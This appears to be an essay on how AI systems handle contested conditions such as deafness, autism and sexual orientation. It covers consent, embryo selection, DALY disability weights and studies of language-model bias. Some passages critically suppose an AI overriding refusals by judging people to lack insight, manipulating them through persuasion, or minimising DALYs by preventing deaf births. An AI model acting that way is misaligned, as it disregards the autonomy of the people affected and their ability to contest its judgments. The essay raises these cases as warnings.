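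Ada's deafness easily meets Wakefield's evolutionary requirement, since it is hard to explain why hair cells contain otoferlin except by its role in hearing. His harm requirement is harder to apply, because Ada belongs both to her parents' Deaf community and to a country where most people think deafness is harmful, and he gives no clear rule for choosing between them. Under his account, she might acquire a disorder if her grandparents adopted her, even though nothing in her ear had changed.

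The welfarist account handles that case better, because moving to a home where nobody signs would make Ada's life worse. But it requires an estimate of how well each girl would live with and without hearing, and nobody has good figures. Barnes would make no such general estimate, but she could still agree that Beth is in trouble, because deafness is a serious problem for a child whose family can't communicate with her.

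Supporters of the four accounts can agree on more than the table shows. They can all accept the biology, offer treatment to a deaf adult who asks for it and respect one who refuses. None of the definitions by itself requires doctors to treat either girl. Anyone who cares about children's welfare can also see that Beth needs a language immediately, and her parents could learn their first signs this week. The supporters disagree about how much research effort deafness deserves compared with, say, childhood cancer, and how strongly an AI should recommend treatment to undecided parents.

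### What separate choices do to a community

Smithsonian magazine's *The FDA Approves the First-Ever Gene Therapy for Deafness* quotes Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a philosopher in Gallaudet's group, as saying that the signing community needs "a critical mass of people" to survive. A school, a theatre or a pool of interpreters needs a minimum number of people to support it, but a family deciding about one child has no reason to consider that minimum.

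Suppose 20 deaf children are born each year in a region with one signing school. All of them would normally attend, and the school needs 10 new pupils a year to stay open. Otarmeni would make little difference, because it would suit fewer than one of those children a year. Now suppose an AI finds treatments as good as Otarmeni for every genetic form of deafness, which covers about half the children, and nine in ten families accept. Eleven children a year still come to the school, and it stays open. If the AI then finds treatments for all the other causes, and families accept at the same rate, only two children a year come and the school closes. The two families who refused treatment lose the school, although every family chose freely and nobody wished them harm.

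Sparrow expects such losses to lead to further losses. A smaller community offers its members less, so more parents choose treatment, and eventually even Deaf parents may decide that their children would be better off hearing. If nearly all Deaf parents came to accept treatment, an AI could not safely conclude that Deaf people never really valued deafness, because the parents would be choosing after the schools and clubs had gone and might have chosen differently twenty years earlier.

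The option of treatment can also weaken the claims of people who refuse it. Tucker (1998), in *Deaf Culture, Cochlear Implants, and Elective Disability*, argued that deafness becomes an "elective disability" once people can have it treated, and, as Sparrow reports, that society then has less duty to pay for support. This argument has some force against an adult who turns down a safe, free and fully effective treatment and then asks for expensive help. It has no force against people whose treatment failed or whose deafness is not yet treatable, and it is unfair to children, who didn't make the decision. Nović writes, "It’s not a choice if there’s only one option," and fears that governments will withdraw legal protections once they see treatment as an easy fix.

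These effects don't justify withholding treatment from Beth. Her parents owe Deaf culture no more than they owe any other culture, and she shouldn't have to stay deaf to keep up a school's enrollment. But an AI that helped a whole country's families one at a time could forecast the school's closure years before any of them noticed. It could tell the government what it would cost to keep interpreters and a smaller school, or to connect deaf children in different regions. Keeping a school open for two new pupils a year would be expensive, but the families who didn't choose treatment shouldn't have to bear the whole burden of a change that gave other families what they wanted.

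## Who has the authority to decide

People can agree on all the biology of a condition and still disagree about treating it, so an AI needs to know whose decision counts. The simplest rule is to treat whatever a competent adult asks to have treated, and nothing else. A competent adult is one who can understand the choice, weigh it and say what they want.

### What consent can settle

If the person with a condition decides whether it should be treated, an AI doesn't need a theory of disease. It can help a deaf man who wants to hear get gene therapy, if the therapy will work for him, and leave alone his Deaf neighbour who doesn't want it. It can help a widow who has trouble sleeping, whether or not grief is a disorder. In 1960, an AI following this rule would have had no reason to treat a gay man who was content, even though the diagnostic manual classified homosexuality as a disorder.

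An AI shouldn't always have to wait for a request. A woman can't ask a surgeon to remove a tumour she doesn't know she has, so the AI should be free to tell her about it and offer treatment. But offers can turn into pressure. If an AI reminded a Deaf man every month that doctors could now treat his deafness, he might give in just to stop the reminders. A very persuasive AI could talk most people into most things, and their requests would then be poor evidence of what they wanted.

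The rule also works only for choices that mainly affect the person making them. Public health officials can isolate a man with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment, because he may infect others. The rule is also of little use to an AI that picks research targets, since people rarely ask for treatments that don't exist yet.

### Requests shaped by stigma

Suppose a gay man asks an AI to make him straight. He is an adult, he understands the request, and his main reason is that his family will otherwise disown him. Under the consent rule, the AI should help. For now it can refuse because no method works. Bradfield (2021), in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, calls the existing practices, known as conversion therapy, discredited and harmful, and links them to depression and suicide. But a much more capable AI might find a drug that works.

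In *Brave new love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu argue that voluntary treatment of adults might then be permissible in rare cases and under strict conditions. Their main example is a student at a yeshiva, a Jewish religious school, whose attraction to men gets in the way of spiritual goals he cares about more. They ask how much of their well-being people like him must give up for social progress that may come too late for them.

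In *Three Harms of “Conversion” Therapy*, Delmas (2014) accepts that this student might benefit but argues that nobody should develop the treatment. Once it existed, relatives and clergy could press gay people to take it, some out of prejudice and some out of real concern. Gay people who declined would have to justify staying as they were. In a hostile society, changing could also be sensible for each person but disastrous for gay people as a group, because those who remained would face more stigma. Delmas calls this "oppression by choice", a term from the philosopher Ann Cudd. *Brave new love* also raises a concern about oppression in its subtitle, and *Expanding the Romantic Circle* adds that effective treatments might shrink queer populations and isolate the people left.

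Part of this argument is that the treatment would remove what Delmas considers the most persuasive ground for respecting gay people under oppression, namely that they can't control their orientation. But tolerance might survive on other grounds, since many countries protect religious belief even though people can and do change their religion.

Her argument is stronger against an AI than against a doctor, though, because an AI that gave the same answer to everyone who asked would make the treatment an ordinary option everywhere at once. A psychiatrist who helped one desperate student would hardly change how anyone else thought about being gay.

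Stigma is not always a reason to refuse treatment. Surgeons remove facial birthmarks for people who are tired of strangers staring, and few of us think those patients should wait for strangers to become kinder. But removing a birthmark takes little away from the patient and puts little pressure on others to remove theirs, whereas changing whom a man can love might end his relationship and would pressure millions of other people to change too.

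The AI could ask the man whether he would still want to change if nobody minded that he was gay. Bradfield reports that Candice Delmas and Sean Aas think the treatment would be largely unnecessary in a society with full sexual equality. They would permit it there, for instance for two straight friends who wanted to become a couple. If the man says he would rather stay gay in such a society, the AI could help him find somewhere to live and meet gay people who share his religion. Even with that help, he may prefer losing his attraction to men to losing his parents and his faith, and refusing him would leave him to suffer from a problem that other people created. The best reason to refuse is the harm the drug would do to others. If the AI refuses for this reason, it should tell him so, and not pretend that he is confused about what he wants.

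### Children and the open future

With children, someone else makes the request. American laws against conversion therapy mostly protect minors, and 26 states, including Colorado, had such a ban by March 2026. That month the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Colorado's ban discriminated against the views of a counsellor who only talked with her clients, and told the lower courts to apply a much stricter test, according to Howe's *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* (2026). The Court ruled only on speech, so it didn't decide whether a doctor could give a child a drug.

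Earp and colleagues want legal safeguards to protect vulnerable children from such a drug. Bradfield would allow a safe, effective and reversible treatment even for some children too young to consent. He would require that nothing else could relieve their intense suffering and that the practitioner was independent of any religious organisation. He argues that doctors can treat injured soldiers without approving of war. But the people who injured a soldier don't request the treatment, whereas the parents who request this drug may be the main cause of their child's misery.

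In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a more general standard, the child's right to an open future. He thought adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Parents may make many choices for a child, but they shouldn't close off important choices she could make for herself as an adult.

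*Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Davis, 1997) considers deaf parents who ask genetic counsellors to help them have a deaf child. Counsellors try not to steer their clients, but most assume it is better to hear, so these requests trouble them deeply. If they object that the child will be worse off, the parents can reply that a deaf child will do very well in a Deaf family. Davis therefore weighs the parents' autonomy against the child's future autonomy rather than the child's welfare. She concludes that choosing deafness wrongs the child whether deafness is a disability or a culture, because either way the child will find it hard to live outside the Deaf world.

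One objection is that every upbringing closes options. Bradfield quotes Claudia Mills, who thinks parents can't raise children "without steering them, however imperceptibly, toward one option rather than another". A girl who spends her childhood in a gymnastics hall will probably never become a concert pianist. If parents had to keep as many options open as possible, they might have to give their children every talent an AI could supply. Feinberg's standard is more believable as a limit, which would mean that parents shouldn't permanently close off something important without a very good reason. People will still disagree about what is important. A child who can both hear and sign seems to have the most open future, but her Deaf parents may answer that full membership of their community was one of her options too.

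Leaving the decision to the child works well when treatment can wait. Facial surgery to make a boy with Down's syndrome look more typical can wait until he is old enough to say whether he wants it. But when a treatment works much better early in life, waiting can take the choice away from the child. Suppose a treatment for some form of deafness works in 90% of babies but only 10% of adults, and that 60 of 100 deaf babies would grow up wanting it. If doctors wait, it will not work for 54 of the 60 who want it. If they treat all 100 babies, they will give hearing to 36 people who would have refused it, and the treatment will not work for 6 who would have wanted it. Treating early therefore leaves 42 people with an outcome they would not have chosen, compared with 54 if doctors wait. But if only 40 of the babies would grow up wanting the treatment, those numbers become 58 for treating early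 and 36 for waiting.

A powerful AI might forecast such numbers quite well, but they depend on what the doctors do. Most people who grow up hearing will be glad they can hear, and many who grow up deaf will be happy as they are. An AI could truthfully predict that a child would later approve of whichever decision was made, so it can't use her future approval to choose between them. It can still compare the two childhoods, including whether she would have a language from the start in each.

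Children can also take part in the decision before they turn 18. The National Deaf Children's Society thinks families are nearly always best placed to decide, but it wants deaf children involved as early as possible. It expects doctors to follow a British legal principle called Gillick competence, which allows a child under 16 to consent to a treatment they understand. A six-year-old who pulls off the outer part of her cochlear implant every morning may be too young to give or refuse consent, but her parents should try to find out why she does it.

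### Refusal, capacity and insight

Some adults are unable to make a particular decision. Suppose a woman with psychosis believes that her neighbours are poisoning her water. She refuses an antipsychotic drug, saying she isn't ill. Her psychiatrist says she lacks insight. The psychiatrist Anthony David proposed in 1990 that insight has three parts: recognising that you have a mental illness, recognising that experiences such as hearing voices are symptoms of it, and accepting treatment. A patient can have some of these without the others. Another patient, for example, might agree that her voices are symptoms but refuse a drug that leaves her too sleepy to look after her children.

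A patient's capacity to make a decision depends on how she reaches it, not on whether her doctor agrees with it. In 1993 an English court heard the case of C, a man with paranoid schizophrenia who had gangrene in his foot. His doctors thought he would probably die unless they amputated his leg below the knee, but he refused. He also falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine. The judge ruled that he understood the decision well enough to refuse, and C survived without the amputation.

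Psychiatrists who rely on insight, meaning a patient's awareness of being ill, have a serious reason to do so, because psychosis can damage the judgment a person needs to notice it. Some people who recover say they wish someone had stepped in sooner. Critics answer that a clinician can say "no insight" about any patient who disagrees, including those who have tried the prescribed drug and hated it, or who understand their voices in religious terms.

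Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and governments must provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this strictly. It told governments to replace guardianship, in which someone else decides for the person, with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options and the person decides. If helpers can't find out what the person wants, they should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests. Many psychiatrists think this goes too far. For example, a man who believes he can fly may clearly want to step off a balcony, and a week later be glad that someone stopped him.

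For most decisions, though, helping someone decide is better than appointing a guardian, and AI could make that help much cheaper. In *Transforming Perceptions*, Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues describe how societies have denied people with cognitive disabilities the right to make their own decisions, and suggest that AI could serve as a "cognitive copilot". An AI could explain a choice in ten different ways, and remind a woman what she said about a drug when she was well. Hadar Souval and colleagues also warn that capable AI might raise people's expectations of normal human performance. Someone who decides well with help might then look incompetent without it.

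An AI's judgments about insight could also become self-confirming if nothing a person says can count against them. Suppose an AI decides that 100 people who refuse a treatment lack insight, and treats them all, but it is wrong about 20 of them. The other 80 recover and thank it, so it records that their insight has returned. The 20 it was wrong about keep objecting, so it records that they are still ill, and its mistakes don't appear in its records.

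To avoid this, the AI needs evidence other than the refusal. It could test the woman's water. It could ask her to explain the case for the drug and why she rejects it. It could also predict what will happen without treatment, for example that she will stop drinking within a week, and reconsider if she doesn't. If she wants to challenge its judgment, she should be able to appeal to a person, or at least to something other than a copy of the same model.

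These checks are much less useful for a contested condition. If an AI claims that a contented autistic man doesn't realise what he is missing, his contentment can't prove it wrong, and there may be no event like dehydration that the AI could predict to test its claim. Amodei fears that the people least able to make good decisions will refuse help. This fear carries the same danger, because an AI could treat any refusal as a sign that the person needs the help.

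### Choosing who will be born

People who don't exist yet can't ask or refuse. In 2002 a deaf American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, became widely known for using a sperm donor with a family history of deafness to improve their chances of having a deaf child. Sparrow thinks we can understand much of their wish by asking whether parents owe a child the best possible life or the widest possible opportunities. These could differ, since the deaf son of signing parents might have fewer careers to choose from than a hearing boy but find it easier to talk to his family.

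In this case, Davis's argument faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A different donor would have given the couple a different child, so no choice of donor could have given their actual son a more open future. The problem doesn't arise for a baby who already exists, because she is the same child whether or not she is treated.

Julian Savulescu avoids the difficulty by comparing possible lives, which doesn't require showing that anyone was harmed. Under the principle he named procreative beneficence in 2001, people choosing among possible children should pick the one they can expect to have the best life. He offered it as moral advice that no one should be forced to follow, and he thought couples such as Duchesneau and McCullough should be free to choose a deaf child.

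Critics ask why it would be wrong to have a child with a good life if nobody is worse off as a result. They also worry that the principle seems to favour girls, because women live longer on average, and lighter skin in a racist country. Savulescu could exclude harms from prejudice, as he and Kahane do when they define disability, but the child would still have to live in that country. An AI that followed the principle would also need to rank whole lives, which is much harder than finding a gene for Tay-Sachs disease.

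In 2008, the British Parliament limited the choice of embryos and donors by law. According to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008), clinics must not prefer embryos known to have an abnormality that carries a significant risk of serious disability or illness over embryos not known to have one. The same rule applies to donors. *Reproductive liberty and deafness* (2008), which opposed the clause while Parliament was debating it, says its purpose was to prevent people from choosing deaf donors in order to have a deaf child.

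The rule doesn't require anyone to test embryos, and it doesn't stop deaf couples from conceiving without IVF. But if only one of two tested embryos has a gene for deafness, a deaf couple can't prefer that one, while a hearing couple may prefer the other. Whether the rule applies depends on whether deafness is a "serious" disability, and Barnes and Savulescu would disagree about that. The National Deaf Children's Society acknowledges that a few Deaf families may want a deaf child, and takes no position on how society uses embryo testing.

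American companies now sell far more ambitious tests, which calculate polygenic scores. These add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's chance of developing a disease or trait. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) puts the price at up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents. Orchid reports only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus adds eye colour, acne and left-handedness. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* lists ADHD among Nucleus's predictions. A company can offer a score for ADHD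 without calling ADHD a disease, and parents can still use the score to choose an embryo that is less likely to develop it.

Christian Ward, a Las Vegas accountant with type 1 diabetes, told NPR that he wanted to spare his child a life of watching blood sugar. How much an embryo's genetic risk score could help depends heavily on the baseline risk. In the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an ethics committee explains that choosing embryos by score might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35% among people of European ancestry. But only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the risk falls by just 0.12 percentage points, and about 830 couples would have to use the test to prevent one case. If a child's risk were 5% because of family history, the same reduction would prevent one case for every 57 couples.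 An AI that told every couple only about the 35% reduction would mislead most of them.

The committee recommends that clinics not offer these tests at all for now. Most of the data come from adults of western European origin, and a gene that lowers one risk may raise another. The committee also rejects the argument that parents' autonomy is enough to justify the tests. A parent's consent wouldn't be enough in any case, because the test helps choose another person. James Tabery, a bioethicist, imagines disappointed parents telling their child that they paid for intelligence.

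Polygenic embryo testing is illegal in Britain. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, Thompson sets out the position of the country's fertility regulator, which he runs. Yet British patients get scores from American companies, as described in *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, from Progress Educational Trust. *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, also from the Trust, argues that the law leaves these patients worse informed, because they may legally obtain the scores but clinicians may not help patients use them. Some will presumably ask a chatbot instead. It could explain the difference between 35% and 0.12 percentage points, but if it also ranked the embryos, it would be doing what British law forbids clinics to do.

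### Can a community refuse for its members?

Disability activists have long demanded "nothing about us without us", and the National Association of the Deaf asks for something similar in genetic research. The demand to take part is hard to fault. Deaf researchers might have insisted, for instance, that a trial measure how well children communicate in addition to the quietest sound they can detect. But if governments also acted on the association's opposition to gene therapy for deafness, the association would in effect have a veto over the treatment.

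Suppose 100 adults have the same condition, and 70 oppose a treatment that the other 30 want. The 70 can refuse the treatment if it exists, but a veto would deny it to the 30. So a veto needs a stronger justification than the majority's dislike of the treatment. Delmas's argument could justify a veto if the treatment's existence would seriously harm those who refuse it, and those who want it would gain mainly by escaping prejudice. A treatment to change sexual orientation comes close to meeting both criteria. A treatment for deafness partly meets the first, because signing schools may close, but a deaf woman who wants to hear her daughter sing isn't asking only to escape prejudice.

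A vote also depends on who belongs to the group. People who went deaf at 60 far outnumber people who grew up signing, and would probably vote differently. If people who accept treatment no longer count as members, those who remain will seem more and more united against it, even if nobody has changed their mind. To learn what people with a condition think of a treatment, an AI would also have to ask those who have taken it, including those who regret it.

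Some people can't take part in a vote. Autistic adults and parents of autistic children may both claim to speak for a boy who has no words and bites his hands, and disagree about a drug that might stop the biting. Being autistic or having an autistic child doesn't give either group the authority to refuse the drug on his behalf. His own parents will usually have to decide. If a cautious trial is safe, they can watch how he responds. He may sleep better and start going to the park again, or he may spit out the tablets and stop laughing at things he used to find funny. Someone who has taken neither side should watch too, because his parents and the activists may both see what they hope to see.

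## How one account of disease gets built into AI systems

A company can build one account of disease into an AI without formally deciding to, consulting any deaf or autistic people, or realizing that the account is disputed. The account can enter through the labels and medical writing the AI learns from, the criteria people use to grade its answers, or the quantity they tell it to reduce.

### Labels, medical writing and grading criteria

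Suppose a hospital trains a program to predict which children doctors will diagnose with autism, using codes from a diagnostic manual as its labels. The program only predicts what a doctor would write, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't justify the labels. But if a software engineer displays the result under the heading "Problems", parents will read it as a discovery about their child.

Language models learn from text, and much medical text describes autism as a defect. *Global Inequality and Future Burden of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a 2026 paper, describes "persistent deficits in social communication and interaction" and a burden that extends to families and communities. Such phrases are common because researchers have to describe autism before presenting their statistics, and the standard description is the easiest to use. Models also learn from memoirs and forums where autistic people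 describe themselves differently, so they need not end up with the medical view. But a company that wants reliable medical answers has good reason to favour journals over forums, which also favours the medical description of autism.

Companies then grade what their models write. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well chatbots answer health questions, uses criteria that physicians wrote. Physicians can judge well whether an answer missed the signs of a stroke. But a criterion for answering the mother who asks about her autistic son's hand-flapping might give five points for recommending behavioural therapy and none for asking whether the flapping bothers him. A chatbot trained to score well on that criterion would recommend therapy. A company that recruited mainly psychiatrists, who in the Finnish survey were the most inclined to call mental states diseases, could pass that inclination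 on to millions of users without anyone having argued for it.

### Turning conditions into lost years

The quantity an AI has to reduce matters most when the AI picks research targets or acts by itself, because it will judge every option by that quantity. An obvious candidate is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which health agencies use to compare diseases. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. For each year, researchers calculate:

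DALYs = (deaths × years each person had left) + (people with the condition × disability weight)

"Disability" here means any loss of health, even a short one. A disability weight of 0 means full health, and 1 means a loss equivalent to death. Most researchers take their weights from the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) coordinates. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* covers 440 health states.

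Experts chose the early weights. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains that, for the 1996 version, a small group of health professionals compared the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. Critics objected to both the method and the choice of judges. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, the judges came mostly from rich countries and had no direct experience of conditions that mainly affect people in poor ones.

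For the 2010 study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed the public and reported the results in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). Interviewers questioned 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. Respondents compared short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. In the household interviews, each description had at most 35 words. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* reproduces the migraine description, which begins "Has severe, throbbing head pain and nausea". *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) later added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

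The researchers worked out the distance between two conditions' weights from how much people disagreed about which condition was healthier. If respondents split evenly on whether a blind person is healthier than a deaf person, the two weights must be close together. The weights for mild anaemia and dementia must be far apart if 95% agree that the person with anaemia is healthier. These answers rank the conditions and space them out but don't connect any of them to death, so some online respondents also compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. Someone who thought preventing 5,000 cases of a condition was as good as preventing 1,000 deaths was in effect giving that condition a weight of 0.2.

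This connection to death is the weakest part of the method. When the researchers asked Europeans the same kind of question, many seemed to answer at random. The team therefore kept using the answers from the earlier web survey, whose respondents were volunteers, nearly all with higher education.

Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health, not well-being. A weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that someone's life is a fifth worse, although an AI could easily use it that way. They chose not to rely on people who have the conditions, because such people know their own condition well but not the ones they would have to compare it with, and because some may have adapted and so underestimate their loss. The first reason is fair, but Barnes would reject the second.

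### The weights for deafness and autism

| Condition | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 | 0.144–0.307 |
| Complete hearing loss with ringing in the ears | 0.316 | 0.212–0.435 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.124–0.260 |
| Autism without intellectual disability | 0.169 | 0.114–0.236 |
| Autism with profound intellectual disability | 0.336 | 0.261–0.418 |

The figures for hearing and sight come from the 2015 paper, and the hearing figures still seem to be in use. *Global burden of complete hearing loss in people aged 70 and above* gives totals for 2023 that work out to about 0.25 per person, which is between the two hearing weights in the table.

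In the 2010 study, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. It rose to 0.215, higher than the weight for blindness, after Salomon and colleagues revised the description to say that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to other people. Those words fit Beth, whose hearing parents don't yet sign, much better than Ada, whose Deaf parents have signed to her from birth. The researchers set out to measure health, but most of the weight for deafness now seems to reflect isolation that a signing family could prevent.

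A description can also leave out too much. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when the researchers added incontinence to the description. An AI that relied on the first figure would have rated paralysis of the legs about as serious as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.045. Weights for drug addiction are higher than in other studies, and the team suspects this is partly because the descriptions named drugs as the cause, while those for other conditions avoided naming a cause. If so, the weights for addiction partly measure disapproval of drug use as well as loss of health.

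People in different countries broadly agree on how to rank the conditions by severity. In the 2012 paper, each survey's results correlated with the combined results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh (0.75). But people can still disagree greatly about the size of the weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people in which 55 of 226 weights differed from the international ones by more than a factor of two. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* puts complete hearing loss at 0.669, roughly the international weight for a severe episode of depression.

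The autism weights come from Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues (2025), in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. They estimate that 61.8 million people were autistic in 2021 and that autism accounted for 11.5 million DALYs, none of them from deaths. They combined the weights for autism and intellectual disability so that the total stays below 1. For autism with severe intellectual disability, the calculation appears to be 1 − (1 − 0.169) × (1 − 0.160) = 0.302, where 0.169 is the weight for autism alone and 0.160 is the weight for severe intellectual disability alone. On these figures, autism is about as great a loss of health as severe intellectual disability. That may be right for someone who can't leave the house because noise is unbearable, but the same weight applies to an autistic accountant who lives happily on her own, for whom it is hard to believe.

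### How one number changes the order

Suppose 10 million people have a lasting condition that never kills anyone. If its disability weight is 0.2, it accounts for 2 million DALYs a year. Another disease kills 50,000 people a year who would each have lived another 30 years, which adds up to 1.5 million DALYs. An AI that ranked conditions by DALYs would start with the nonfatal condition. If that condition's weight were 0.1, it would account for only 1 million DALYs, and the AI would start with the fatal disease.

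The order changes at a weight of 0.15, and the real weights are too imprecise to settle such a close comparison. The uncertainty interval for autism without intellectual disability runs from 0.114 to 0.236, which includes weights on both sides of 0.15. The revised description of complete hearing loss adds a phrase about isolation, which raises the total for 10 million people from 330,000 DALYs a year to 2.15 million. That would be enough to put deafness ahead of a disease that kills 50,000 people.

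The estimated burden of a condition depends on the number of people who have it just as much as on the weight. The study's estimate of autism's prevalence more than doubled between its 2019 and 2021 editions, from 369 to 788 per 100,000 people. Santomauro and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to excluding studies that had counted only people already diagnosed. The change in method was probably an improvement, but it would roughly double the estimated burden of autism even if no autistic person's life had become worse.

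A sensible planner would also ask what a treatment costs and how well it is likely to work. If an AI could cheaply cure almost anything, those questions would matter less, and its choices would depend more on the estimated burden.

A bigger problem is which changes lower the DALY total. Treatment can lower it, since the weight for a lost leg falls from 0.173 to 0.039 when treated. But a deaf woman has the same weight whether or not she has interpreters, a good job and signing friends. An AI could greatly improve the lives of a million deaf people by providing such support without changing the total. It could lower the total by choosing embryos, because a hearing child born in place of a deaf one would save 0.215 DALYs a year, or about 17 over an 80-year life. An AI told only to minimise DALYs would therefore have reason to prevent deaf people from being born rather than hire interpreters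 for them.

Disability advocates also object to what the measure implies about saving lives. If a surgeon saves a hearing man who then lives 40 years in full health, the total falls by 40. If the man is deaf, the surgeon prevents the same 40 lost years but adds 40 × 0.215 = 8.6 years of disability, so the total falls by only 31.4. An AI that had one operating theatre and minimised this total would save the hearing man, although the deaf man has just as much to lose. Its designers could answer this objection by adding a rule that every life saved counts equally, but they would also be admitting that they don't really want the AI to minimise the total.

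The case for DALYs is that money and staff are limited, so health ministries need a way to compare conditions. A ministry that counted only deaths would spend almost nothing on migraine. Santomauro and colleagues concede that the descriptions of autism could be "simplistic, incomplete, and potentially stigmatising", and that many autistic people object to having their diagnosis called a disorder. But they argue that without weights, governments might give too little priority to services that autistic people need and often can't get. Autistic people helped design and write the study, and the researchers want future surveys to consult autistic people on the descriptions and weights.

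This is a good argument for counting autistic people who need support, but a much weaker one for trying to prevent autism. An official could cite the same 11.5 million DALYs for either purpose. An official who reads the paper can see that its authors want better services, but an AI given only the total to reduce would not have that information.

### What language models write about disability

Researchers have started to test language models for assumptions about disability, mostly by examining the models' output. In *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), four small models (Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B) judged whether each of 2,121 sentences was ableist towards autistic people. The researchers checked the models' judgments against 283 sentences on which two autistic graduate students agreed. The models accepted descriptions of autism as a "deficit"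 or an "illness", even after seeing 58 examples that people had labelled anti-autistic. But they often objected to "aspie" and "autie", which some autistic people use for themselves.

The models misread "aspie" when they objected to it, because they ignored who was speaking. The result about illness is harder to interpret, because the researchers had to assume that describing autism as an illness is ableist in order to mark the models wrong. Some parents and some autistic people would deny that, so the test compares the models with one side of the dispute.

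Disabled people also disagree among themselves about such language. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories about people with disabilities like their own. Their agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the disability, on a scale where 0 is no more agreement than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers merged their comments into one set for each story and had GPT-4o produce another. More than 100 other disabled people then rated both sets without knowing that one was based on human comments. They agreed with the two sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred the AI's set overall and 23.4% preferred the human one.

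That is some evidence that a model can explain ableist language in a way many disabled people accept. But the participants all had degrees and some training in diversity or disability. GPT-4o had also written the stories and drafted the summaries of the human comments. Readers praised the AI's consistent style, but any single writer would be more consistent than a summary of many people's notes.

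*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 35 questions, such as how to make workplaces more accessible, and counted how many of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. Average coverage ranged from 44% for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1. Most models often mentioned vision, hearing and mobility but rarely speech. GPT-4.1 had also drafted the questions and helped mark the answers, so its first place is not very convincing, though the researchers used a second model as a check. They also put autism under "Sensory Processing & Cognitive Disorders", so even a test of whether models include disabled people relied on a classification that many autistic people reject.

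Park and colleagues looked for assumptions about autism that might appear only when characters interact. In 120 simulations, GPT-4o mini played four students working on a group assignment, one of them autistic. When questioned afterwards, non-autistic characters reported difficulty with an autistic partner 58% of the time and with another non-autistic partner 43% of the time. In 77% of cases, they said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. Yet the autistic characters rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10. The model seems to have portrayed autistic people as hard to work with and grateful for special treatment. But the researchers asked the characters directly about autism, which may have led the model to produce a difference, and fictional students are only indirect evidence of how it would treat a real one.

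None of these studies shows what a model would do if it controlled money, appointments or embryo tests. Research on hiring comes closer. Park and colleagues describe earlier research in which ChatGPT compared résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. It often added very positive comments about that résumé while subtly playing down the candidate's experience. Positive language about a disability is therefore poor evidence that a model will treat disabled people fairly. An AI could call autism a natural variation in every conversation and still spend its research budget on preventing it. A better test would be to give the AI that budget and a list of projects, change only the description of autism, and compare how it spends the money.

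The models in these studies are also old or small. Even in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), the models that judged ableist language had at most 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably much better at recognizing who is speaking and why. But a model can't determine whether autism is an illness just by understanding text better, so its answer will still depend on what its developers reward in training.

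### The opposite error

A company that worries about this might make the mistake of training its model to avoid describing any disability as bad. Bombieri and colleagues found signs of that mistake in posts that three models wrote as disabled people. An automatic measure of tone rated between 96% and nearly 100% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of Reddit posts by real disabled people as negative. GPT-4o mini's posts contained no signs of depression, even when the researchers asked it to write as a person with depression. Words such as "grateful" and "journey" were typical of the models, while the real people wrote more about pain, doctors and jobs.

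Rules about language can make this worse. Smith and colleagues first gave GPT-4o guides to ableist language, and found that its comments became inconsistent and too critical. Their examples of subtle ableism include the phrase "suffers from". A journalist describing a stranger may do well to avoid it, but a woman with arthritis can judge for herself whether she suffers from it. If an AI helping her write to her doctor changed "I suffer from arthritis" to "I live with arthritis", the doctor might not realise how much pain she was in.

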